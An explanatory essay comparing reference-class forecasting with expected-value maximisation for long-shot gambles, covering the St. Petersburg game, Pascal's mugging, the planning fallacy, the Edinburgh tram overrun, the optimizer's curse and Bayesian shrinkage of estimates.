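# Reference-class forecasting and expected-value maximisation for high-payoff gambles in AI

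## The question and the ideas it needs

Reference-class forecasting and expected-value maximisation are two ways of deciding about an uncertain venture. A reference-class forecaster looks up how similar ventures turned out and expects about the same again. For each option, an expected-value maximiser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the largest sum. The two methods mostly lead to the same decision on everyday choices. They differ on long shots, where a huge claimed payoff can account for almost all of the sum even though similar ventures have seldom succeeded. Many arguments about artificial intelligence involve this conflict, because the hoped-for and feared outcomes are very large and the track record is short.

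Suppose a donor has one grant to make. She can buy 100 units of good for certain (a unit might be a year of healthy life) or fund a project that, according to its analyst, has a 1% chance of producing 50,000 units and will otherwise produce nothing. On the analyst's figures, the project's expected value is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 units, five times that of the certain option. But comparable past projects yielded about 10 units each, a tenth of the certain option.

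The two numbers differ because 500 comes from a model of this particular project and 10 comes from what happened to other projects. If the payoff is 50,000 units, an expected value of 500 implies a 1 in 100 chance of success, and an average yield of 10 implies 1 in 5,000. The project matches the sure 100 units at a chance of 1 in 500. Overestimating the chance by just over a factor of five is therefore enough to make the sure thing better for the donor, and few people could tell a 1-in-100 prospect from a 1-in-500 one by studying its business plan.

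### The vocabulary

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson give the example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Its expected value is (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 1) = $4.50, so someone who cares only about the dollars should take the bet. Utility is the scale of value whose expectation a decision-maker maximises, and it need not be proportional to money or lives. For most people, a second million dollars matters less than the first, so it adds less utility. The donor above counts every unit of good equally, so her utility is the number of units.

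A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to forecast from, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. If the donor finds sixty earlier projects that she judges comparable, and three of them paid off, the base rate of success in that reference class is 5%. Another donor might judge a different set of projects comparable.

In forecasting, an inside view is a prediction based on the details of the case, and an outside view is one based on the record of a reference class. In the example from the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a team planning a school curriculum can estimate the time needed from the syllabus and the people on the team, or from how long earlier teams took to do similar work. People also use the two terms for other contrasts, such as one's own judgement versus a judgement that takes account of what others think. Because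 of this, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that everyone stop using "outside view". The forecasting sense is the one relevant to gambles.

A prior is the probability distribution someone holds before taking a given estimate into account. Before opening the analyst's report, the donor might think that a project of this type most likely yields between 0 and 30 units, and hardly ever more than 1,000.

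Finally, a distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, unlike height. One billionaire in a room of a hundred people would largely determine their average wealth, while the tallest person alive would barely change their average height. Heavy tails make a record of modest results hard to interpret. Suppose the donor knows of twenty past projects, each of which had a 1% chance of a jackpot. The chance that all twenty missed is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82%. That chance would fall to 5% only after roughly 300 projects without a jackpot. A short run of disappointing results is therefore poor evidence against the analyst's 1% estimate, though it doesn't support the estimate either.

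### The St. Petersburg game

Expected value ran into trouble early. In September 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent a colleague a puzzle about rolling a die until a six comes up. Gabriel Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728, and it takes its name from the St. Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel wrote about it ten years later. In the version given in *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. Heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8. The prizes double as their probabilities halve, so each possible ending adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

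½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Anyone who maximises expected money should pay any finite price for a single game. Yet the player has a one-half chance of winning no more than $2 and a three-quarters chance of winning no more than $4. Nearly all of the expected value comes from very unlikely outcomes. If the game stops after thirty flips, the top prize is about a billion dollars, but the expected value is only $30. The one-in-a-billion outcome contributes as much to that $30 as heads on the first flip.

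Cramer argued that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. One of his suggestions was that its worth might grow as the square root of the amount. On that scale, his version of the game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, is worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli reached a similar answer with a logarithm. This work introduced utility as an idea separate from money, but it did not solve the puzzle because, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934, the prizes can be raised enough to offset the player's declining interest in money. The modern game therefore pays 2ⁿ units of utility, which makes the expected utility infinite again, although every prize is finite.

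The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anybody who offers the game is a liar, since no bank could cover the prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that accepting still has infinite expected utility as long as the player gives the offer any probability above zero of being genuine.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) turned that last thought into a story about a robbery. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for repeated powers. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987; 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes with that many layers; and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. Yudkowsky's target was Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme for setting priors in which a hypothesis's probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest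 computer program that describes it. A very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so the threat's probability shrinks far more slowly than the number of lives in it grows, and the product of the two stays astronomically large. Yudkowsky offered no solution, but wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. A person would laugh the stranger off, but he worried that an AI built to act on the calculation might let such threats override everything else at stake.

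In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into a promise and used smaller numbers. His mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Blaise Pascal a deal: hand over the wallet tonight and get back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal sensibly answers that the chance of getting that much is far lower. The mugger next claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will deliver on any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, or one "util", and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. Pascal's expected gain is 100 utils, against the one he gives up. He has said that his utility is unbounded and that he does not believe in risk aversion, so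 he finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet. The mugger's trick is to get Pascal to commit to a probability before he hears the size of the promise. Whether Pascal was right to do so is discussed with the replies to the mugger.

Both stories borrow from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God's existence because the reward is infinite. They differ from the wager in that their rewards are finite. *Pascal's Wager* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives betting on God an expected utility of p × ∞, which is infinite for every probability p above zero, and betting against God a finite one. Critics point out that tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on God then has the same expected utility as betting outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. The same is true of any other plan with some chance of ending in belief. This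 objection doesn't apply to the mugger's offer. He assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite", so tossing a coin over whether to hand over the wallet would halve Pascal's expected gain. Hájek and Jackson point out that the wager could also work with a finite reward, provided it is large enough to outweigh the doubts of the most sceptical person in the audience who gives God any chance at all.

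A Pascal's mugging requires both a vast stake and a minute probability. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes mistakenly apply the name to anything with high stakes. The donor's project is a long shot, but the 1% probability the analyst claims is too high for a Pascal's mugging.

### Is the estimate right, and is the rule right?

Someone may refuse a long shot because she disputes the numbers or because she rejects expected-value maximisation. In the first case, the donor might conclude from the record that the chance of success is about 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 100. The project's expected value then falls from 500 units to about 10, so she still maximises expected value by taking the sure 100. In the second case, she accepts that a 1% chance of 50,000 units has an expected value of 500, but still declines it. She has then given up the rule, at least for this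 kind of case, and needs to explain what rule she follows instead.

A case with undisputed odds separates doubts about the estimate from doubts about the expected-value rule. Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares a charity that saves one life for certain with one that has a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ lives, which makes ten lives in expectation. The example stipulates the probabilities, so a reader who still prefers to save the one life is objecting to the rule. The St. Petersburg game also isolates the rule, because everyone knows the odds of a fair coin. The mugger's offer raises both doubts at once, which is a large part of why people argue past each other about it.

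A ceiling on utility is harder to classify. The economist Kenneth Arrow, for one, held that a rational person's utility must have an upper bound, because otherwise the St. Petersburg game would have infinite value. A person with such a bound still follows the rule of maximising expected utility, but the bound can give her reason to turn down a gamble whose odds she fully believes. If the donor valued 50,000 units no more than she now values 5,000, the project would be worth at most 50 to her, and she would choose the sure 100.

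Different evidence bears on the two questions. More data on past projects can show whether analysts of this type overstate or understate their chances, but it can't settle whether a true 1-in-a-billion chance of something enormous deserves its full weight. That depends on what rational choice requires. Treating the two questions as one can also lead to double counting. A donor who cuts the 1% to 0.02% because of the record, and then dismisses the project because 0.02% is so small, needs a separate argument for the second step.

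### Four positions

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that planners rely too heavily on the details of their own case and should forecast from similar past cases. A donor who followed their advice would value the project at about 10 units and take the sure thing. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 for combining the estimate with a prior. This moves the estimate toward the prior, and the less reliable the estimate is, the further it moves. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The donor would then value the project at between 10 and 500 units, depending on how much she trusts the analyst.

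Other views concern the rule rather than the estimate. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022) defends following expected value even when the probabilities are tiny, a position called fanaticism. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) hold instead that one can treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The naturalist Buffon did similarly in 1777, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Even the pessimistic estimate of 1 in 5,000 for the donor's gamble is above Buffon's threshold, so applying it leads to the same evaluation as Wilkinson's view. The evaluations would differ if the analyst instead estimated a one-in-a-million chance of 500 million units, which has the same expected value of 500.

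## The case for forecasting from similar past cases

People planning a project tend to overlook how similar projects turned out, even when they know. Daniel Kahneman gives the example of a team of academics and teachers he joined to write a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long it would take, ranging from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. He said that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years (Bent Flyvbjerg, *From Nobel Prize to project management*, 2006). He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

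The same expert had made both forecasts. He knew the record but didn't consult it until somebody asked. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named this pattern the planning fallacy in 1979. One story is weak evidence, but later experiments measured the effect.

### How far off planners are

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave a realistic date for handing it in, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their realistic date, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they exclude four students who had still not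 finished two semesters later.

The students' forecasts were still informative, since those who predicted a longer wait tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Asking for worst-case dates did not make individual forecasts more accurate. The worst-case dates missed by 23.2 days on average and the realistic ones by 22.6, because the worst-case dates were too late for some students and still too early for others.

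Buehler and colleagues ran four more studies to find the cause. When they had students think aloud while predicting, the students talked mostly about their plans and little about their past. They attributed earlier delays to outside events that were unlikely to recur. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experience with the new prediction. Observers who forecast other people's completion times drew more on the past, but they overestimated how long the tasks would take.

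Researchers have since found the same underestimation in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks, according to the literature summary in *Backward planning*. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help. In two studies with 322 participants, Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, found that people on average said they finish slightly later than they predict, but this awareness did not make their next prediction less optimistic.

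### The five-step correction

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a remedy in their 1979 paper on intuitive prediction. The forecaster (1) selects a reference class, (2) finds out how outcomes are distributed in it, (3) makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, (4) assesses how well such estimates predict outcomes, and (5) moves the estimate toward the class average by an amount that depends on step 4. The last two steps amount to a formula:

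corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The best estimate is the class average if forecasts are worthless (r = 0), and the intuitive estimate needs no correction if forecasts predict the order of the outcomes and the relative gaps between them perfectly (r = 1). In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher's expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The expert believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert to a correlation of 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

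The donor with one grant to make can use the same formula. Comparable projects averaged 10 units of good and her analyst claims 500, so the corrected value is 10 + 490r. This exceeds the sure 100 units once r is above about 0.18, so even a fairly poor forecaster's estimate could justify the long shot. This result warrants caution, because a single correlation poorly describes a class in which nearly every project does little good and a rare one does an enormous amount.

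The formula also leaves most of a shared bias in place. For a student who predicts 33.9 days, when the class average is 55.5 and r is 0.77, it gives 38.9 days, which is still more than two weeks too early. Regression toward the average corrects forecasts that are too extreme, but when a whole group is too optimistic, the natural correction is to add the group's average error to everyone's forecast. Governments adopted something close to the second correction.

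### The Edinburgh tram

Flyvbjerg reduced the method to three steps: choose a class of past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in it. For transport, he turned the last step into an "uplift", a percentage that planners add to their cost estimate. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes this as a simplification of the method that Kahneman and Lovallo proposed. It requires no judgement of how good the forecaster is, and because every project in a class gets the same percentage, it does not change how planners rank those projects.

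The percentages came from completed projects. Rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, after inflation, and road projects 20.4% more. In a class of 46 rail projects, half had overrun by no more than about 40%, and four-fifths by no more than 57%. A rail planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 57% to the forecast. A planner who accepts a 50% chance adds 40%, which suits a funder with many projects because savings on some can offset overruns on others.

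The engineering firm Ove Arup first used these figures in October 2004, when it reviewed the plan for Line 2 of a new Edinburgh tram for the Scottish Parliament. The promoters forecast a cost of about £320 million, made up of a base cost of £255 million and a 25% allowance for contingency and optimism. Arup applied the uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million at 50% certainty and £400 million at 80%. It added that even these estimates were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects about to be approved and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

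Nobody can check those figures directly, because the scheme changed. In December 2007 the city council approved Phase 1a, a line from the airport to Newhaven, at £498.1 million, which no longer included the uplift. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) traced its removal in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*. An estimate from 2005 included 24% for risk and optimism. By 2007 the council's tram company was relying on its own list of risks and a computer simulation, which gave a 15% allowance on construction costs and supposedly 90% certainty. Government data for rail showed that 90% certainty required an allowance of about 70%. The company argued that its contracts would pass the risks to the builders, so optimism bias would be "near 0%" once it had signed them. At one stage it had also used just three road schemes as the tram's reference class.

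The line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and stopped at York Place, well short of Newhaven. The inquiry's chair, Lord Hardie, gave the reported cost as £776.7 million and his best estimate of the true cost as £835.7 million, in a statement printed in The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report published today* (2023). The council spent another £207.3 million to reach Newhaven, according to The Herald's *Edinburgh tram inquiry reveals litany of avoidable failures*.

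Flyvbjerg and Budzier had calculated the overrun at 52% after inflation, before the inquiry published its higher total. That is between the 40% and 57% uplifts, so the overrun was ordinary for a rail project, although the comparison makes the project look better than it was, because only part of the route was delivered. If the tram company had added 57% to its 2007 base estimate of £449 million, the total would have been about £705 million. Adding 40% would have given £629 million. The available funding was £545 million, so councillors could have seen from either figure that they probably could not afford the line.

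Lord Hardie named the main construction contract as the principal cause of the failure. Its terms led to disputes, and work stopped at one site after another until the parties settled them. A forecaster could hardly have predicted those disputes in 2004. The reference class includes the effects of such problems without anyone having to list them, which is its main advantage over a register of foreseeable risks. Still, one project whose outcome fell within a wide range is only weak evidence that the range was right.

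### Bias, deception and selection

Forecasts could be too favourable for three different reasons, which call for different corrections. If planners sincerely believe their own overoptimistic forecasts, as the thesis students did, then showing them how similar past cases turned out should help, because they want to be right and can make the correction themselves.

Promoters who understate costs on purpose don't want accurate forecasts. Flyvbjerg describes cities competing for scarce national funds, where a city that submitted an honest forecast would lose to the others. He concludes that the method has little potential there unless promoters have an incentive to be accurate. He wants independent reviewers to do the forecasting and promoters to bear the risk if their own figures are wrong, with professional or even criminal penalties for people who keep producing misleading forecasts. *Delusion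 and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) is more hopeful, because a forecast built from actual outcomes bypasses both delusion and deception. The calculation does bypass them, but a promoter who knows that a reviewer will add 57% can lower the base estimate to compensate, or argue for a reference class with smaller overruns.

Choosing the project with the lowest cost estimate can lead to an overrun even if everyone is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten teams propose projects that would each cost £100 million, and their estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of £20 million. The lowest of the ten estimates will on average be about £69 million, so a funder who picks it can expect an overrun of about 45%. This is a case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to disappoint. The right correction applies only to the winning estimate,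 and its size depends on how noisy the estimates are and how many proposals competed.

Selection weakens Flyvbjerg's argument against honest error as the main explanation for overruns. He argues that honest errors would average out near zero, whereas actual overruns don't. But Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau objected in 2013 that honest errors average out across all proposals, and his data cover only projects that somebody chose to build. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) combines selection with deception in saying that the projects that get built are those whose promoters made them look best on paper.

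A forecaster often doesn't need to decide how much self-deception, dishonesty and selection each contributed to past errors. An uplift calculated from built projects already includes whatever effect each had, so it can be applied to a new project that has come through the same process. It would overcorrect an estimate for a project that hasn't. For example, if the donor's analyst studied one project picked at random, a discount based on the winners of grant competitions would be too harsh.

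### Tests and critics

Governments use reference-class forecasting widely, but few studies have directly tested its accuracy. Friesdorf tested it on personal projects in four studies with 1,425 participants, who recalled how long relevant past projects had taken before predicting how long the current one would take. Their predictions were less optimistically biased in three of the four studies. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real business projects to compare the method with simulations and with extrapolation from a project's progress so far. They found it the most accurate for both cost and time.

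Reference-class data also has to be updated. When Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the 2004 rail class with a larger, newer one, the 40% mark had fallen and the 80% mark had risen, which means typical projects had done better than the old table implied and bad ones had done worse. The British government's guidance still used the old data.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the underlying research in 2018. They argued that measuring overruns from an early budget inflates them, since designs and scope change between approval and construction, and that nobody had shown that delusion or deceit caused the overruns. Flyvbjerg and several co-authors replied that the budget at the decision to build is the right baseline because decision-makers relied on it, and that failing to allow for scope changes is itself a form of optimism. The dispute matters a good deal for preventing overruns but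 less for forecasting them, because if scope changes regularly raise costs, a forecast based on past projects will already include that increase.

Tim Neerup Themsen (2019) studied how officials arrive at the cost estimates of large public projects and concluded that reference-class forecasts can be inaccurate too. The tram planners' three road schemes show how judgement can still affect a forecast through the choice of class. Flyvbjerg also concedes that contractors tend to spend a reserve simply because it exists. A generous uplift can therefore cause the predicted overrun and make the forecast look accurate. To prevent this, he recommends combining uplifts with tight contracts and strict cost control.

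### Bold forecasts and timid choices

Kahneman and Lovallo warned that a better forecast can lead to a worse decision. Their 1993 paper describes two errors that managers make because they treat each problem as unique. They forecast too optimistically because they ignore the record of similar projects, and they choose too cautiously because they weigh each risk alone instead of as one of many they will take. The first error leads them to take more risk and the second to take less, so the two may partly cancel.

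Suppose a project gains $150 if it succeeds and loses $100 if it fails, with an even chance of each. Its expected value is $25. A manager who feels losses twice as strongly as gains scores it at (0.5 × 150) − (0.5 × 200) = −25 and turns it down. If he wrongly believes the chance of success is 65%, he scores it at 27.5 and goes ahead. If he then uses a reference class to correct his estimate to 50%, he will reject a project that was worth doing. But if his company ran a hundred independent projects like this one, it would expect to gain $2,500, with a less than 2% chance of losing money overall.

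Correcting the manager's forecast fixes his estimate but not his aversion to losses, which affects how he chooses. To counter that timidity, Kahneman and Lovallo suggest treating the project as one of many, much as they suggest looking at many past projects to counter bold forecasts. Treating the project this way works well at even odds, but it helps the donor less, because he is considering a long shot and can make only one grant.

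The economist Albert Hirschman went further and praised ignorance of the difficulties. He argued from a study of eleven projects that planners underestimate both the obstacles and their own ingenuity. They start projects they would have refused had they known the difficulties, then find ways to make them succeed. He called this the Hiding Hand. If this pattern were typical, accurate cost forecasts would do harm by stopping good projects.

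Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the idea on a much larger sample and found that Hirschman's pattern was rare. More often, over-optimistic planners had failed to foresee both high costs and low net benefits. After several critics objected, Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, agreed that benefit overruns sometimes outweigh cost overruns, but maintained that this is not typical.

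Flyvbjerg's answer is fair to Hirschman, who claimed that the pattern was typical. It is less conclusive for someone who maximises expected value, because counting projects gives a small success the same weight as an enormous one. If one venture in a hundred repays the losses of the other ninety-nine, the portfolio is worthwhile even though the typical venture fails. To rule that out, one would have to add up the benefits as well as count how often they exceeded the forecast.

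### When the average is unreliable

Costs have the same problem of rare extremes, and there are enough data on information technology projects to show it. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects from companies and United States government agencies. Among the 4,677 projects for which the ratio of actual to estimated cost could be calculated, the median was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, and overruns were about as frequent as savings. A minority of projects with very large overruns raised the mean to 1.8. The most extreme was a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

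Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the ratio of actual to estimated cost fits a power law, with density proportional to x^−2.3 at ratio x. About 12% of these projects cost more than ten times their estimate, and about 5% cost more than twenty times. Under a normal distribution, such overruns would hardly ever occur. A power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has a finite mean but infinite variance, so the sample average converges very slowly and the usual margins of error around it are meaningless.

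The worst project in the data cost about 280 times its estimate. It adds 0.06 to the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost across 4,677 projects, but would add about 6 in a class of 46, the number behind the rail uplifts. A forecaster with a class that small would conclude that IT projects cost several times their estimate if the class included such a project, and that they overrun modestly if it didn't. The sample probably also understates the danger, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no figures for abandoned projects, and because firms that track their costs and agree to share them may be better run than most.

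Percentiles are steadier because one extreme project barely moves the 50% or 80% mark, so an uplift based on them remains usable. But the 80% mark doesn't measure how bad the worst fifth of overruns can get, which an expected-value calculation has to include. For some stretches of the upper tail, the fitted exponent drops below 2. If it stayed below 2 all the way up, the expected overrun would be infinite, like the expected prize in the St. Petersburg game, and the average of a reference class would tend to keep rising as the class grew.

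## The case for combining the estimate with a prior

A donor who relies only on the record of similar projects, or only on her analyst's estimate for this one, ignores the information in the other. A Bayesian uses both. She starts from a prior that describes projects of this kind, treats the analyst's figure as evidence with some margin of error, and arrives at a posterior, her probability distribution after accounting for that evidence. One argument for this approach is the optimizer's curse, which makes the lowest of several honest cost estimates too low on average.

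### Why the best-looking option disappoints

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler start with three options that are each worth zero. An analyst estimates their values with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one, so each estimate taken alone is unbiased. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate is selecting the largest of the three errors, so on average she expects a value of 0.85 and gets zero. With thirty options, the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value grows to about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

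A short proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) covers unbiased estimates in general. Compare the option with the highest estimate to the option that is truly best:

(true value − estimate) of the chosen option ≤ (true value − estimate) of the best option

This inequality holds because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is at most as high. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is best doesn't depend on them. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, and it averages less than zero whenever errors can give a worse option the highest estimate.

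The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ in value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. A reader's query led them to an error in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, published new figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart:

| Distance between true values | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
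|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a distance of one, people pick the best option almost three times in four but still overestimate its value by about half a standard deviation, so ranking options well doesn't prevent people from overvaluing the one they choose.

### What the right prior repairs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to calculate the posterior mean of each option and choose the option with the highest. The posterior mean is the average true value across all the situations in which the analyst would have produced exactly these estimates. The average true value of whichever option the decision-maker picks therefore equals its posterior mean, so her average surprise is zero. There is also no other way of using the same estimates that gives a higher true value on average, because she always takes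 the option with the highest mean given the evidence.

Both results require the right prior. Suppose the true values of three options vary around zero with a standard deviation of one, and so do the errors in their estimates. The highest estimate then averages about 1.20, but the option it describes is worth only about 0.60 on average. Someone who knows both standard deviations will halve every estimate and correctly expect an average of 0.60. Someone who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of three will cut each estimate by only a tenth. She will expect an average of 1.08, which is 0.48 too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that this mistake is common, because people who know little tend to hold priors that are too wide.

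Halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged, so in that example the correction affects the budget but not the choice. The choice can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine were off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they ranged from 36 to 60. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label would have yielded five fewer coins than choosing the one with the accurate label.

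A careful chooser could have avoided that box without knowing the contents of any of the nine. The variance of the nine labels is about 71.5, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so only about 7% of the variation seems to reflect real differences and the other 93% is error. Shrinking the gap between the 60 and the labels' average of 48.6 by 93% gives an estimate of about 49, just below the certain 50. Nine labels are too few to estimate a variance well, but a chooser who has several estimates and knows how large their errors are can sometimes derive a prior from the estimates themselves.

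### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky made a related argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and ranked charities by the result. They defended this by saying their estimates were as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought that made little difference, because a rough estimate far above what charities usually achieve is more likely to reflect a large error than a large effect.

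He also thought that taking rough estimates literally gave charities bad incentives. A charity could say it worked on whichever programme had the highest estimate and then publish nothing about its results, because details could only lower its rating. Donors would have little reason to pay to investigate the programme they thought was best.

Most people already make the adjustment Karnofsky wanted when they read reviews. They would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate used a formula to do this, adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real reviews. Three five-star reviews then give a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70. The site offered no reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews over one or a hundred, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed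 dramatically when it lowered the number.

Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for a normal prior and a normally distributed error. If the prior has standard deviation s and the error has standard deviation e, then

posterior mean = (prior mean ÷ s² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The posterior variance is 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²), which is smaller than either variance alone. The formula can also take the form

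posterior mean = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Kahneman and Tversky's five-step correction has the same structure, with a correlation in place of w. Karnofsky's charts use a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and an estimate of 10. The formula gives these results as the error grows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
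|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

In the last row the error is as large as the estimate, so the true value could easily be zero, and the estimate has almost no effect on the combined result. Cutting the estimate by 75%, as a cautious donor might, would leave 2.5, which is about 25 times too high. Karnofsky objected to such flat discounts because their size doesn't depend on how reliable the estimate is or how far it is from the prior.

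The formula also explains why he prefers conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. One estimate of 10 with an error of 3 gives a posterior mean of 1, while four independent estimates of 10 with the same error give about 3.1. If all four rely on the same faulty assumption, they raise the posterior mean little more than a single estimate would.

### The donor's gamble

The value of charitable projects varies more by factors than by fixed amounts, so the formula applies more naturally to the logarithm of value. On a base-10 scale, 10 units of good becomes 1, 100 becomes 2 and 500 becomes 2.70. The following calculation is an illustration that uses assumed spreads and does not come from any of the works discussed.

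Suppose that the donor's analyst typically misses by a factor of ten in one direction or the other, an error of 1 on this scale. The quantity he is estimating is the project's true expected value, meaning the figure he would reach with unlimited time to study it. Suppose also that the expected values of comparable projects centre on 10 units with a spread of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of them are between 3 and 32. The class then has a weight of 1/0.5² = 4 and the estimate a weight of 1:

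(4 × 1 + 1 × 2.70) ÷ 5 = 1.34

Converted back from logarithms, that is about 22 units, which is the median of the posterior. The mean is higher because the distribution has a long upper tail. It equals the median multiplied by 10 to the power of 1.15 times the posterior variance. The variance here is 0.2, so the mean is about 37 units. A donor who maximises expected value declines the project because 37 is less than the sure 100.

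With a wider class she accepts it. The centre, the estimate and the error are the same in every row of this table:

| Spread of the class | Weight on the estimate | Posterior median | Posterior mean | Decision by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 22 | 37 | Decline |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 71 | 270 | Accept |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 150 | 940 | Accept |

A wider spread favours the project in two ways, because it gives the estimate more weight and lengthens the posterior's upper tail. The donor switches from declining to accepting at a spread of about 0.74. The centre of the reference class matters much less. She would still decline at a spread of 0.5 if the class centred on 30 units instead of 10, and still accept at a spread of 1.5 if it centred on a hundredth of a unit. Whether similar projects usually achieve 5 units or 20 therefore matters less to her decision than how often one turns out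 a hundred times better than usual.

The spread is also harder to learn from a record, since a short one will probably include none of the rare successes. A record also contains only results, which depend on luck as well as each project's expected value. If the class centres on 10 with a spread of 1.5, its average is about 3,900 units, so, strangely, the donor should have preferred a random project from it to the sure 100 before she read any report. The analyst's estimate of 500 then lowers her expectation. If she believes that 10 is the average of the class and not its midpoint, the posterior mean at a spread of 1.5 falls from 940 to about 150. She still accepts, but the spread at which she changes her mind rises to about 1.2.

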